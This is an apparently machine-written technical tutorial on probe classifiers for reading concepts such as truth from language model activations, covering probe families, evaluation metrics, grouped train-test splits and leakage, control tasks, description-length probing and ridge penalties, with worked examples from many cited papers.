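# Choosing probe classifiers and grouped train-test splits for reading concepts from language model activations

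## What a probe is and what its test score measures

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label, such as whether the input text is true, from a language model's activations. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers the model computes at one layer and one token position. Researchers train the probe on some labelled texts and test it on others. If it predicts the test labels well, they call the label decodable, meaning that a probe from a stated family can predict it from activations on unseen data. A probe family is the set of functions that training can select from, such as all linear functions.

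The term "probe" comes from work on image recognition. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of image classification networks, and compared these classifiers to thermometers placed throughout the model. In ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. A year earlier, language researchers had begun using classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a survey of that line of work, writes the probe's score as a function of the probe, the model, the model's training data and the probe's dataset, so a high score does not depend on the model alone.

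### From labelled texts to a table of vectors

Marks and Tegmark (2023) built a simple probing dataset in *The Geometry of Truth* by filling the template "The city of [city] is in [country]" with right and wrong countries. Turning such sentences into training data for a probe takes four steps.

1. Give each text a label y, here 1 for true and 0 for false.
2. Run each text through the model with the model's weights frozen, so that nothing in the experiment changes the model.
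3. Pick one layer and one token position, and keep the activation h found there. It has d numbers, where d is the model's hidden size, typically several thousand.
4. Store h next to y.

One labelled activation vector is a row. The probe sees only the rows, never the text.

The choice of token position matters. The last token is a common choice because the model has processed the whole text by then. Marks and Tegmark tested positions by swapping activations between a true and a false statement, one position and layer at a time, and recording where the swap moved the model's answer between "TRUE" and "FALSE". For LLaMA-2-13B, they chose layer 15 and the full stop that ends the statement. When they used the last word instead, the main variation in the vectors sometimes followed the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" formed a cluster whether they were true or false.

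Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, also read the last token, at layer 14 of 32 in LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B and layer 21 of 48 in Gemma-3-12B. Other designs pool over all the tokens of a text.

### Two basic probes

Both standard probes are linear. Each computes a score w·h = w₁h₁ + … + w_d h_d and compares it with a threshold. They differ in how they find the weight vector w.

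Logistic regression turns the score into a probability:

p(y = 1 | h) = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training looks for the w and b that minimise the average cross-entropy over the n training rows,

−(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)],

which is large when the probe gives a confident wrong answer. Most implementations add a penalty on the length of w, since with more dimensions than rows many different weight vectors can fit the training labels perfectly. A typical recent set-up is that of *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026): final-token activations with their mean subtracted, no b, a mild penalty, and 70% of each dataset for training.

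The difference-of-means probe needs no optimisation. Let μ₁ be the mean activation of the positive training rows and μ₀ that of the negative ones. Then

w = μ₁ − μ₀, and the probe predicts 1 when w·h > w·(μ₁ + μ₀)/2.

The threshold is the score of the midpoint between the two means. Expanding the squares gives ‖h − μ₀‖² − ‖h − μ₁‖² = 2[w·h − w·(μ₁ + μ₀)/2], so the rule assigns h to the nearer mean.

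Some papers, such as *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), set the threshold at zero instead. This gives the same answers only if the midpoint scores zero, as it does after subtracting the overall mean from a dataset with equal classes. For example, if μ₁ = (3, 1) and μ₀ = (1, 1), then w = (2, 0) and the midpoint scores 4. A zero threshold would label even μ₀, which scores 2, as positive.

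The two methods can find quite different directions in the same data. Marks and Tegmark give a case where truth lies along one direction, and some unrelated feature lies along another that is not at right angles to it. The unrelated feature averages out of the two class means, so their difference still points along truth. Logistic regression, on classes that a plane can separate, converges to the direction with the widest gap between them, and this tilts away from the truth direction to cancel the interference. The tilt is useful for classifying more data of the same kind. It is a drawback for someone who wants to know which direction stands for truth. (For data of the same kind, Marks and Tegmark themselves add a correction to the mean difference that produces a similar tilt.)

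### Accuracy, balanced accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of test rows that the probe labels correctly. It is misleading when one label is rare. For example, if 90 of 100 statements are true, a probe that labels every statement true has an accuracy of 0.9. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity (the share of positive rows labelled correctly) and specificity (the share of negative rows labelled correctly). The probe in this example has a balanced accuracy of (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

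Unlike both of these measures, AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't need a threshold. It equals the probability that a random positive row scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose two true statements score 2.1 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.9 and −1.0. The true statement scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Accuracy with a threshold of zero is also 0.75. Adding 5 to every score leaves the AUROC at 0.75 but lowers the accuracy to 0.5, because every row is then above the threshold.

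AUROC is therefore convenient for comparing directions, but it can be high even when the chosen threshold fails on new text. One check is to fix the threshold on one kind of text and apply it to another. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) does this for a probe that separates test prompts from ordinary use. The paper picks the threshold that maximises balanced accuracy (equivalently, sensitivity + specificity − 1) on the training datasets, then applies it to different datasets. Accuracy followed AUROC closely from layer to layer, so the threshold seems to have worked on the new datasets in that case.

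The choice of measure can also change which probe looks best. In a comparison in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026), the configuration with the highest AUROC (0.906) had an F1 of 0.50, while another with an AUROC of 0.892 had a higher F1 of 0.54. F1 combines the share of flagged rows that are positive with the share of positive rows that the probe flags, and false alarms lower it sharply when positives are rare.

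The kind of probe can matter much more than this. Sadeghi and Becker compared the plain mean difference with a version corrected for the spread of activations within each class, using the same models, layers and texts for both. On held-out texts about truthfulness and sentiment, the corrected direction reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the plain one reached 0.60 to 0.89.

### What the training, validation and test sets are for

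Experimenters usually divide the rows into three sets. They use the training set to fit the probe's w and b, the class means, and any mean they subtract from the activations. They use the validation set to compare fitted probes and choose the layer, token position, probe family, penalty strength and usually the threshold. They then score the final choice once on the test set. In the tutorial *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) reserve the word "test" for data that play no role in development. By that standard, a set used to choose the layer is a validation set, even if its file is named "test".

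Layer choice is probably where probing experiments break this rule most easily, because it is natural to plot the score against layer and report the peak. That peak is biased upwards. Suppose a label cannot be decoded at any of 40 layers, so the true AUROC is 0.5 at every layer, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.03. If the errors were independent, the best layer would score about 0.56 on average. Errors at neighbouring layers are correlated, so the actual bias is smaller, but not zero.

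*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), which probes whether a model's attempt at a problem is correct, reports the maximum score over layers and notes that it held out no separate data for choosing the layer. One way to avoid this problem is to fix the layer in advance, as Sadeghi and Becker did. In a later sweep over ten depths, their layer was within 0.004 AUROC of the best layer in every model. Another way is to choose the layer by cross-validation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) did this and chose layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. A later cross-validation run favoured layer 30, which suggests that the exact peak means little.

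Cross-validation is the usual remedy when rows are scarce. In k-fold cross-validation, the experimenter divides the rows into k parts, called folds, trains on k − 1 of them, scores the probe on the remaining one, and repeats until each fold has been used for scoring once. The k scores are then averaged. If the experimenter also has to choose a layer, that must happen within each round. The experimenter divides the training folds again into inner folds, uses them to find the best layer, and scores only that layer on the outer fold. With 5 outer folds, 4 inner folds and 32 layers, this nested procedure takes 5 × (4 × 32 + 1) = 645 fits. Baygin and colleagues caution that the k probes share most of their training rows, so error bars based on the spread of their scores don't reflect the uncertainty that k independent experiments would give.

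### Rows, groups and leakage

The obvious way to divide rows between the training set and the test set is a row split, which assigns each row independently at random. Rows often come in groups, which are sets of rows that share a source, such as a person, a word, a question or a template. A grouped split puts all of a group's rows in either the training set or the test set. Here are six invented statements about three cities, with one split of each kind.

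| Row | Statement | Group | Label | Row split | Grouped split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The city of Lyon is in France. | Lyon | true | train | train |
| 2 | Lyon lies in France. | Lyon | true | test | train |
| 3 | The city of Osaka is in Peru. | Osaka | false | train | train |
| 4 | Osaka lies in Peru. | Osaka | false | test | train |
| 5 | The city of Quito is in Ecuador. | Quito | true | train | test |
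| 6 | The city of Quito is in Kenya. | Quito | false | train | test |

Suppose a probe has learned only that activations for Lyon go with "true" and activations for Osaka go with "false". Under the row split, it labels both test rows correctly and scores 100%. Under the grouped split, the training rows don't include Quito. Because the probe uses only the city, it gives rows 5 and 6 the same label and gets one of them right, so it scores 50%, which is chance.

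The row split has caused leakage, which means that training used information about the test rows that would be absent in the use the score is meant to predict. Leakage can occur when rows from the same group are in both the training and test sets. It can also occur when someone computes a mean, or selects the most promising dimensions, on all the rows before splitting them.

Whether a row split is appropriate depends on the probe's intended use. If the probe will only ever classify further statements about Lyon, Osaka and Quito, it can fairly use what it learned about these cities in training, and the row split gives a reasonable estimate of its accuracy. *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026), an audit of models that predict the motion of small drones, also ties its test to an intended use. It examines only whether access to the same flight recording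 changes scores when the aim is to predict a new flight, and does not claim that every random split is invalid.

Grouping also reduces the amount of independent evidence. Baygin and colleagues give the example of 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people, which count as 30 independent units for any claim about new people. The table likewise holds three independent units, not six. Repeating a row split with new random assignments does not help, because rows from the same group can still land in both the training and test sets. Averaging over the repetitions gives a more stable score, but that score still does not measure performance on new groups.

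### Three claims about decodability

"The label is decodable" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own kind of test.

- The label is decodable for new rows from known groups. A row split tests this.
- The label is decodable for new groups. A grouped split tests this, provided that the experimenter has grouped by whatever will be new in use.
- The label is decodable for new kinds of text. Testing this takes texts that differ from the training data in topic, format or origin.

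The grouped split in the table supports a claim about new cities but not about new kinds of text, because rows 5 and 6 have the same sentence template as rows 1 and 3.

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tests one kind of probe in all three ways. The probe detects five types of error in variants of a set of base problems. In all five models, AUROC differed by at most 0.003 between an ordinary five-fold split and a split that kept all variants of a problem together, and in three of them the grouped score was slightly higher. Probes trained on four of the error types still detected the fifth. A grouped split therefore does not always lower the score, but only running both splits could show that the gap here was negligible.

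The claim about new kinds of text is often the one that matters in practice, and it is the most open-ended, since there is no limit to how new a text can be. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that Google DeepMind built to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Their training, validation and test data share no prompts, and every test set differs in kind from the training and validation data. Some test sets contain long inputs or jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards), neither of which appears in the training data. They choose the threshold on the validation data, so the test also measures whether that threshold still works on new kinds of text.

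### Decodable does not mean used

A good score on any of these tests shows that the activations contain the information in a form the probe can read, but not that the model uses that information. Belinkov attributes this limitation to the probe being trained separately on vectors the model has already produced, with the model's own task playing no further part. To show that it does use the information, an experimenter has to change the activations and observe what the model does.

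Such experiments often find a mismatch between the information a probe can decode and the information the model uses. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained tiny models to close nested brackets in the right order. On the harder versions of the task, a probe could predict the nesting depth from the activations with a correlation of about 0.67, but removing the directions it used did not reduce the models' accuracy. Blocking only the attention link from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by 0.97. However, further interventions suggested that the depth information does feed into that link, so the models may use it indirectly.

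*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) broke down activations from a full-sized model, Gemma-2-9B, into thousands of features. It then listed the features most aligned with a truth probe and the features to which the model's True/False answer was most sensitive. The two lists overlapped by about 12%. Removing features on both lists flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features on only the probe's list and 1% for random features.

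Conversely, a low probe score is weak evidence that a model does not use the information in an activation. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in image models that count objects, swapping certain middle-layer activations changed the count even though probes recovered little about the count from those activations.

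## Control tasks and whether a probe reads the representation or learns the task

A probe's good score can come more from its own training than from the model. In part-of-speech tagging, for example, a probe labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. Most words take the same tag nearly every time they occur. If an activation merely identifies the word, a flexible probe can memorise each training word's tag and get most of the test data right, even if the activation encodes no grammar.

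Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure whether a probe reads the representation or learns the task. They trained the same kind of probe on a control task, which the probe can solve only by memorising words.

### Random labels for words

A word type is a distinct word, such as "run", no matter how often it occurs. Hewitt and Liang built their control task for tagging in four steps.

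1. Count how often each of the 45 tags occurs in the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences with hand-made grammatical labels.
2. For each word type, draw one tag at random, in proportion to those counts. "Run" might get "adjective".
3. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever the sentence.
4. Train a probe from the same family on the same activations with these new labels, and score it on the same held-out sentences.

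Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The control task's random tags have nothing to do with English, so the probe must identify each word from its activation and memorise that word's tag. High control accuracy therefore means that the probe can memorise tags for many words.

The activations came from the first contextual layer of ELMo, a recurrent network from 2018. Language models are now transformers, so the percentages for a current model would probably differ from those below. The default neural network probes had 1,000 units in each hidden layer.

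| Probe | Setting | Tagging accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | default | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear | dropout 0.4 | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| One hidden layer | dropout 0.4 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Two hidden layers | dropout 0.4 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 |
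| Linear | rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer | 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers | 10 units | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

Adding a hidden layer to the linear probe raised tagging accuracy by 0.1 points and accuracy on the control task by 21.6 points. The extra capacity went almost entirely into memorising, though the linear probe also memorised a good deal.

Dropout, which sets a random share of the probe's inputs or hidden units to zero during training, was then the most popular way to restrain a probe. It slightly lowered the selectivity of the neural network probes on this task. Cutting the hidden layers from 1,000 units to 10 worked much better and lowered tagging accuracy by only 0.1 points. Training on 10% or 1% of the 39,832 sentences also helped, presumably because a grammatical rule takes fewer examples to learn than a list of words. Weight decay, a ridge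 penalty on the probe's weights, could give both high accuracy and high selectivity, but only at some strengths, which were not obvious in advance. Stopping training early made little difference to tagging.

The results were less clear for a harder task, predicting which other word in the sentence each word depends on. The control task randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word, or to the last word. A bilinear probe, the nearest equivalent of a linear one, reached 89.0% accuracy with a selectivity of 6.6. A probe with one hidden layer reached 92.3% with a selectivity of −0.7, and one with two hidden layers reached 93.9% with a selectivity of 1.9. Hewitt and Liang accepted that the larger probes might be finding real syntactic information that a bilinear function cannot extract, so selectivity alone doesn't settle which probe to use.

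They also found that the linear probe tagged slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher tagging accuracy may only be because words are easier to identify from it. Subtracting selectivity from tagging accuracy gives control accuracies of 71.2% for the first layer and 65.2% for the second, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe.

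*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found the same problem with a probe that works by prompting the model. The probe scored 74.48% on a control task for tagging, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task, although other tests in the paper suggested that it was the least likely to learn the task by itself. The paper therefore questions the assumption that control accuracy measures the probe alone.

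### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) gave the strongest reply to Hewitt and Liang in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They hold that probing is meant to estimate how much information an activation carries about a label. If so, there is no reason to limit the probe's capacity.

Write T for the label and R for the activation. The entropy H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the activation, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The mutual information is the difference:

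I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

Nobody knows H(T | R), because it depends on the true probabilities p(t | r) of each label given each activation. A probe supplies estimates q(t | r). Its expected cross-entropy on new data, H_q(T | R), is the true uncertainty plus a term for the probe's error:

H_q(T | R) = H(T | R) + E[KL(p ‖ q)].

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so

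I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R).

For English tagging with activations from BERT, an early transformer, Pimentel and colleagues estimated the entropy of the tags, H(T), at 3.61 bits and got a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits from their best probe. The activations therefore carry at least about 3.38 bits of information about the tag. A weaker probe with a cross-entropy of 0.50 bits would give a lower bound of only 3.11 bits, which is also correct but less tight. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task, because a probe can only learn the task from information that is in the activations.

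The same mathematics leads somewhere awkward, as Pimentel and colleagues point out themselves. Let S be the input sentence. The information that S and R jointly carry about T can be split in two ways:

I(T; S, R) = I(T; S) + I(T; R | S) = I(T; R) + I(T; S | R).

The model computes the activation R from the sentence S by a fixed rule, so R adds no information about the label T once S is known, and I(T; R | S) = 0. Hence I(T; S) = I(T; R) + I(T; S | R) ≥ I(T; R), which means the activation cannot hold more information about the label than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce exactly the same activation, R also determines S, and I(T; R) = I(T; S).

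A perfect probe would therefore measure only how much information English sentences contain about their tags. It would get the same result from BERT as from a network with random weights, as long as both gave every input a distinct representation. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers really want to know how easily a probe can extract the information, but say that they had no satisfactory definition of ease.

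Their experiment shows how far practical probes are from perfect ones. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. In principle, BERT's activations must carry at least as much information about the tag as the word alone does. Yet the estimate for BERT was higher in only five of eleven languages. In the other six, the probe on BERT had the larger error, so even the best of 50 trained probes partly measured how easy the information was to extract.

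The lower bound on mutual information can also fall to zero for reasons unrelated to how accurately a probe classifies. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) probed five variants of a vision-language model for the answer letter to multiple-choice questions. In all five, the probe's accuracy at one position was more than 25 points above its accuracy on random labels. In three of them, the bound was still zero because the probe's cross-entropy exceeded the entropy of the labels. A few confident errors can raise the cross-entropy this much even when the probe often picks the right answer.

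I think the reply is a good argument against using selectivity as a general measure of probe quality. It is less convincing as advice to use the largest probe available, because larger probes give better estimates of a quantity that does not distinguish a trained model from an untrained one.

### Counting the bits it takes to learn a label

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) defines how easily labels can be extracted from activations without requiring a small probe or a control task. Suppose Alice has the activations and the labels, and Bob has only the activations. The measure is the number of bits Alice must send for Bob to recover all the labels. If the labels follow a pattern that a probe learns quickly, Alice can send fewer bits.

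Their online code proceeds as follows.

1. Alice and Bob agree on a probe family, a training method and a random seed, and divide the n rows into successive blocks.
2. Alice sends the first block of labels without a probe. With K possible labels this costs log₂ K bits per label.
3. Both train the same probe on the labels sent so far. They have the same data and the same seed, so they get identical probes.
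4. Alice uses this probe to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
5. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until no labels remain.

If t₁ is the size of the first block, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ),

where the sum runs over all later rows and each probability comes from the probe trained on the preceding blocks. In Voita and Titov's experiments, the first block held 0.1% of the data, and each later block roughly doubled the amount sent so far.

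This invented example has eight rows and two labels. For simplicity, the probe gives every correct label in a block the same probability.

| Block | Real labels: probability | Real labels: bits | Random labels: probability | Random labels: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows 1–2 | 0.5 (no probe) | 2.00 | 0.5 (no probe) | 2.00 |
| Rows 3–4 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| Rows 5–8 | 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.6 | 2.95 |
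| Total | | 3.25 | | 6.95 |

Sending all eight labels without a probe would take 8 bits. The real labels take less than 4 bits because two examples revealed most of the pattern. A probe trained on far more rows might reach the same accuracy on both sets of labels, but the code would still be longer for the set that took more examples to learn.

On ELMo's input layer, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on the control task's random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), so its selectivity was negative. The online code was 302 kilobits long for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe settings. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

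Code length also distinguished trained from untrained networks, which mutual information cannot do. In another tagging experiment, a probe reached 97.8% accuracy on ELMo's first contextual layer and 95.7% on the same layer of a version with random weights above the input layer. The code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits.

A second method, the variational code, adds the bits needed to describe the probe's weights to the bits needed to encode the labels. It gave similar results and also pruned the probe. For ELMo's first contextual layer, the probe for real tags kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers, while the probe for random tags kept 272 and 260.

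Both codes require choices. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) object that an experimenter can favour any probe by changing the prior, the assumption about which probe weights are likely and therefore take few bits to describe. They recommend plotting accuracy against complexity and reporting the Pareto frontier, the set of probes that no other probe beats on both counts. One of their complexity measures is how well a probe fits its training data when the labels are shuffled.

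*Pareto Probing* also shows why simplicity cannot be the only aim. Very simple probes tagged words best from one-hot vectors, which mark each word's place in the vocabulary with a single 1 and contain no information about context. *Pareto Probing* treats this as a sign that tagging is too easy a test and proposes probing for whole grammatical trees.

### Why a control task needs words to recur

Pimentel and colleagues made a further criticism that matters a good deal for the choice of split. The best possible solution to the control task is a lookup table: return the tag that the word had in training, and for a new word guess the commonest tag. Let s be the share of test rows whose word type also occurs in training, and c the accuracy of always guessing the commonest tag. The lookup table's accuracy is

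s + (1 − s)c.

For example, with s = 0.95 and c = 0.15, that is about 0.96. Hewitt and Liang also noted that the share of familiar words limits the score.

Grouping the rows by word type puts every occurrence of a word on the same side of the split, so s = 0 and the formula gives c, which is chance. A larger probe cannot help, because each word's random tag was drawn independently and the tags of the training words therefore carry no information about the tag of a new one. If the probe guesses tag k with probability q_k, and tag k has probability p_k in the random draw, its expected accuracy is Σ q_k p_k, which can't exceed the largest p_k. In any one draw the score may be a bit higher or lower by luck, especially if a few common words fill much of the test set.

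Selectivity under this split is therefore real accuracy minus chance. If two probes score 0.85 and 0.80 on the real task and c = 0.15, their selectivities are about 0.70 and 0.65, so the gap between them is still 0.05. The low control score also doesn't show that the probes have memorised nothing. A probe that had memorised every training word would get the same score, because none of those words is in the test set.

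This is no loss if the aim is to stop memorised words from raising the score, since the grouped split already does that for the real task. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) probed Llama, Qwen and Gemma models for the number of times a letter occurs in a word. They kept word types disjoint across training, validation and test sets and left out control tasks, reasoning that their split already prevented memorisation.

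The reasoning holds for whole words, the unit they grouped by. But in one of their settings the probe reads the last token of a word, and different words can end in the same token. The probe could therefore still learn a random label assigned to each final token, even though no whole word is in both the training and test sets.

A control task under a grouped split can be misleading when the score is something other than accuracy. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) uses selectivity to follow twelve linguistic properties through the training of two Pythia models. Five of the properties are statistics of words or short word sequences, and the paper scores these by R², the share of variance that the probe explains. R² is negative when predictions are worse than guessing the mean. If none of the test words or sequences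 occurred in the probe's training set, a control probe's predictions for them would be noise, and its R² would probably be negative. Subtracting that negative R² would make selectivity higher than the probe's score on the real property.

Description length has the same problem. If Alice's blocks divide the data by row, later blocks contain words from earlier ones, and memorising those words shortens the code. On ELMo's input layer, even the random tags took about 1/17 of the bits they would have needed without a probe. An experimenter who cares about new words could keep each word type within a single block.

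### Control tasks on current models

Recent papers use "control task" for several different procedures, not all of which can detect memorisation. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) stays close to the original idea. It ran neural network probes on BERT and Sheared-Llama, a pruned Llama model, and found clearly lower accuracy with random labels on all five tasks.

*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffled labels across individual rows instead. Its probes sort the evidence a model has retrieved for a question into three classes. Across 13 models, including Qwen3.5-27B and gpt-oss-20b, they were 69% to 91% accurate with real labels and averaged 33.2% with shuffled ones, which is chance. This usefully checks that the pipeline doesn't produce high scores from noise. But shuffling by row also breaks any link between a group and its label, so a probe that relied entirely on recognising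 groups would fall to chance as well.

*Cosine Misleads* assigns random labels to whole questions. If each question supplies one row, no probe can predict a held-out question's random label better than chance, just as none can predict the random tag of an unseen word. Any probe would then score near chance on the control, so such a score could not support the paper's conclusion that the result is not an artefact of the probe family.

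*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) used a control task as a pass-or-fail check on 1,272 neural network probes and credits it with exposing memorisation. In the cases it describes, however, the probes had learned something on the training set but scored below 0.10 on the test set, so the test score had already exposed them. Its smallest tasks split about 50 distinct inputs into 40 for training and 10 for testing, with eight templates per input, so memorising inputs could not have helped much on the test set.

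*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the control task most carefully. Its probes predict success or failure from an activation at one position in a model's written reasoning. Success rates differ between positions, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. The control therefore shuffles the real labels among the activations at each position, which preserves each position's success rate but randomises which questions are labelled as successes. A probe can beat chance on these labels only by using the position.

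Selectivity, here the real AUROC minus the control AUROC, was positive for all 50 probes at the layers the paper focuses on. It averaged 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. This control is informative because the same positions occur in training and test. It also suggests a general procedure for grouped splits, which is to assign control labels according to whatever still recurs in both training and test.

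### Whether better probe scores go with better grammar

A selective probe might still find structure that has little to do with how well the model handles grammar. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this on 32 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three linear probes to recover a sentence's dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. They chose linear probes partly because Hewitt and Liang had found them to be selective.

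For each model, they then compared the probe's score, the share of correct links in the tree, with the model's accuracy on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has a grammatical sentence and a version with a single error, such as "donates" for "donate" after a plural subject. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

Probe scores barely predicted how well models performed on the benchmark as a whole. The best of the three probes explained about 5% of the variation between models (adjusted R² = 0.049, p = 0.117). Among 13 grammatical phenomena, only anaphor agreement, which covers pairs such as "himself" and "herself", had a significant relationship with any of the probes. Agarwal and colleagues distrust even that result, because the scores of a control probe trained to reproduce distances between fixed word vectors,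 with no syntax involved, significantly predicted performance on irregular word forms.

Most models do well on BLiMP, which leaves little variation for the regressions to explain. The 32 models also include several sizes of the same family, such as four of Pythia and four of GPT-2, so there are fewer than 32 independent data points. This makes a spurious correlation more likely, which is another reason to doubt the result for anaphor agreement.

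The first problem is smaller in a follow-up on four difficult constructions, where the models' accuracy varied widely. Agarwal and colleagues checked, sentence by sentence, whether the probe recovered the one link that decides the answer, such as the link between subject and verb. For most models, the probe's success matched the model's in only 40% to 60% of cases on three of the four constructions. The study covers only English and three kinds of linear probe, but its results don't support ranking models' grammatical ability by probe score.

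## Choosing the penalty in a comparison of five estimators

Hewitt and Liang found that a ridge penalty could make a probe both accurate and selective, but only at some strengths. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the strength affects accuracy. They compared logistic regression with a tuned penalty against four other estimators (procedures for turning labelled activations into a probe).

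Gao and colleagues wanted to use the probes for steering. Steering a model means adding a multiple of a probe's direction to the activations while the model runs, which changes the text it produces. This requires a direction that classifies well and stays roughly the same when a few training rows change, so they scored both properties.

### The five estimators

The benchmark covers six instruction-tuned models: Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion, and Gemma-7B. Each of its six datasets has two labels. STSA contains positive and negative film reviews. Cities, Common and CounterFact contain true and false statements, covering cities, general claims and assorted facts respectively. HateXplain is about hate speech, and Sarcasm contains sarcastic and sincere news headlines. For every model and dataset, Gao and colleagues trained a separate probe on the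 last token's activation at each layer. They repeated this for five random splits of the rows, each with about 64% for training, 16% for validation and 20% for testing.

The estimators are as follows.

- Tuned ridge is logistic regression with a ridge penalty whose strength λ comes from a search on the validation data. This is the method that Gao and colleagues propose.
- Fixed penalty is the same logistic regression with λ = 1/n, where n is the number of training rows.
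- Mean difference is the difference-of-means probe with its threshold at the midpoint. Gao and colleagues call it CAA, after Contrastive Activation Addition, a steering method that uses this direction.
- Gaussian Concept Subspace (GCS) represents a concept by a Gaussian distribution over directions instead of a single direction, and uses averaging to estimate it.
- xRFM is a nonlinear predictor from a family called Recursive Feature Machines. It can also return a direction.

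Tuned ridge and fixed-penalty ridge fit the same class of linear functions to the same rows, so any difference between their scores comes from the penalty λ.

### Why the weights need a penalty

A plane can separate almost any labelling of the training data when there are at least as many dimensions as rows. If there are n rows in d dimensions, with d ≥ n, and no row is a weighted sum of the others, then the n equations w·hᵢ = ±1 have a solution for every choice of signs. Real labels are easier to separate than random ones because the activations carry information about them, so a plane may also separate the classes when n is larger than d.

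Once a weight vector separates the classes, doubling it moves every predicted probability closer to the correct label. As the weights grow, the cross-entropy approaches zero but never reaches it, so no finite weight vector minimises it. For example, if the data are one-dimensional, with one positive row at h = 1 and one negative row at h = −1, the average loss without an intercept b is log(1 + e^(−w)). This is 0.313 at w = 1, 0.0067 at w = 5 and 0.000045 at w = 10. Software that minimises this loss stops only because it reaches its step limit or tolerance.

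The ridge penalty makes large weights costly. The probe now minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−ỹᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where ỹ is +1 for positive rows and −1 for negative ones, and x is the activation after rescaling. The first term is the same cross-entropy as before in a different notation, and the intercept b carries no penalty. In the two-row example, λ = 0.1 gives w ≈ 1.6 and λ = 0.01 gives w ≈ 3.4.

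To find out how often separation happens in practice, Gao and colleagues fitted linear classifiers with very weak penalties to the training data at 28 layers for each of the six datasets. They found a separating plane in 152 of the 168 cases, ranging from 22 of 28 layers for CounterFact to all 28 for Sarcasm. The perceptron, an older algorithm, found one in 144 cases. Some of the fits ended with warnings that they had not converged, so Gao and colleagues treat the result as a diagnostic rather than a proof. The true number can hardly be lower than 152, though, because a plane that makes no training errors proves that the classes are separable.

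Perfect training accuracy is therefore almost uninformative here. For Common, a plane separated the training data at 24 of 28 layers, but no estimator reached 76% test accuracy for any model.

### Tuning λ step by step

Many programs use a parameter C instead of λ. In the scikit-learn library, C multiplies the summed loss and the penalty is ½‖w‖², so λ = 1/(Cn). The fixed penalty λ = 1/n corresponds to C = 1, the library's default. Tuned ridge uses the following steps for each model, dataset and layer.

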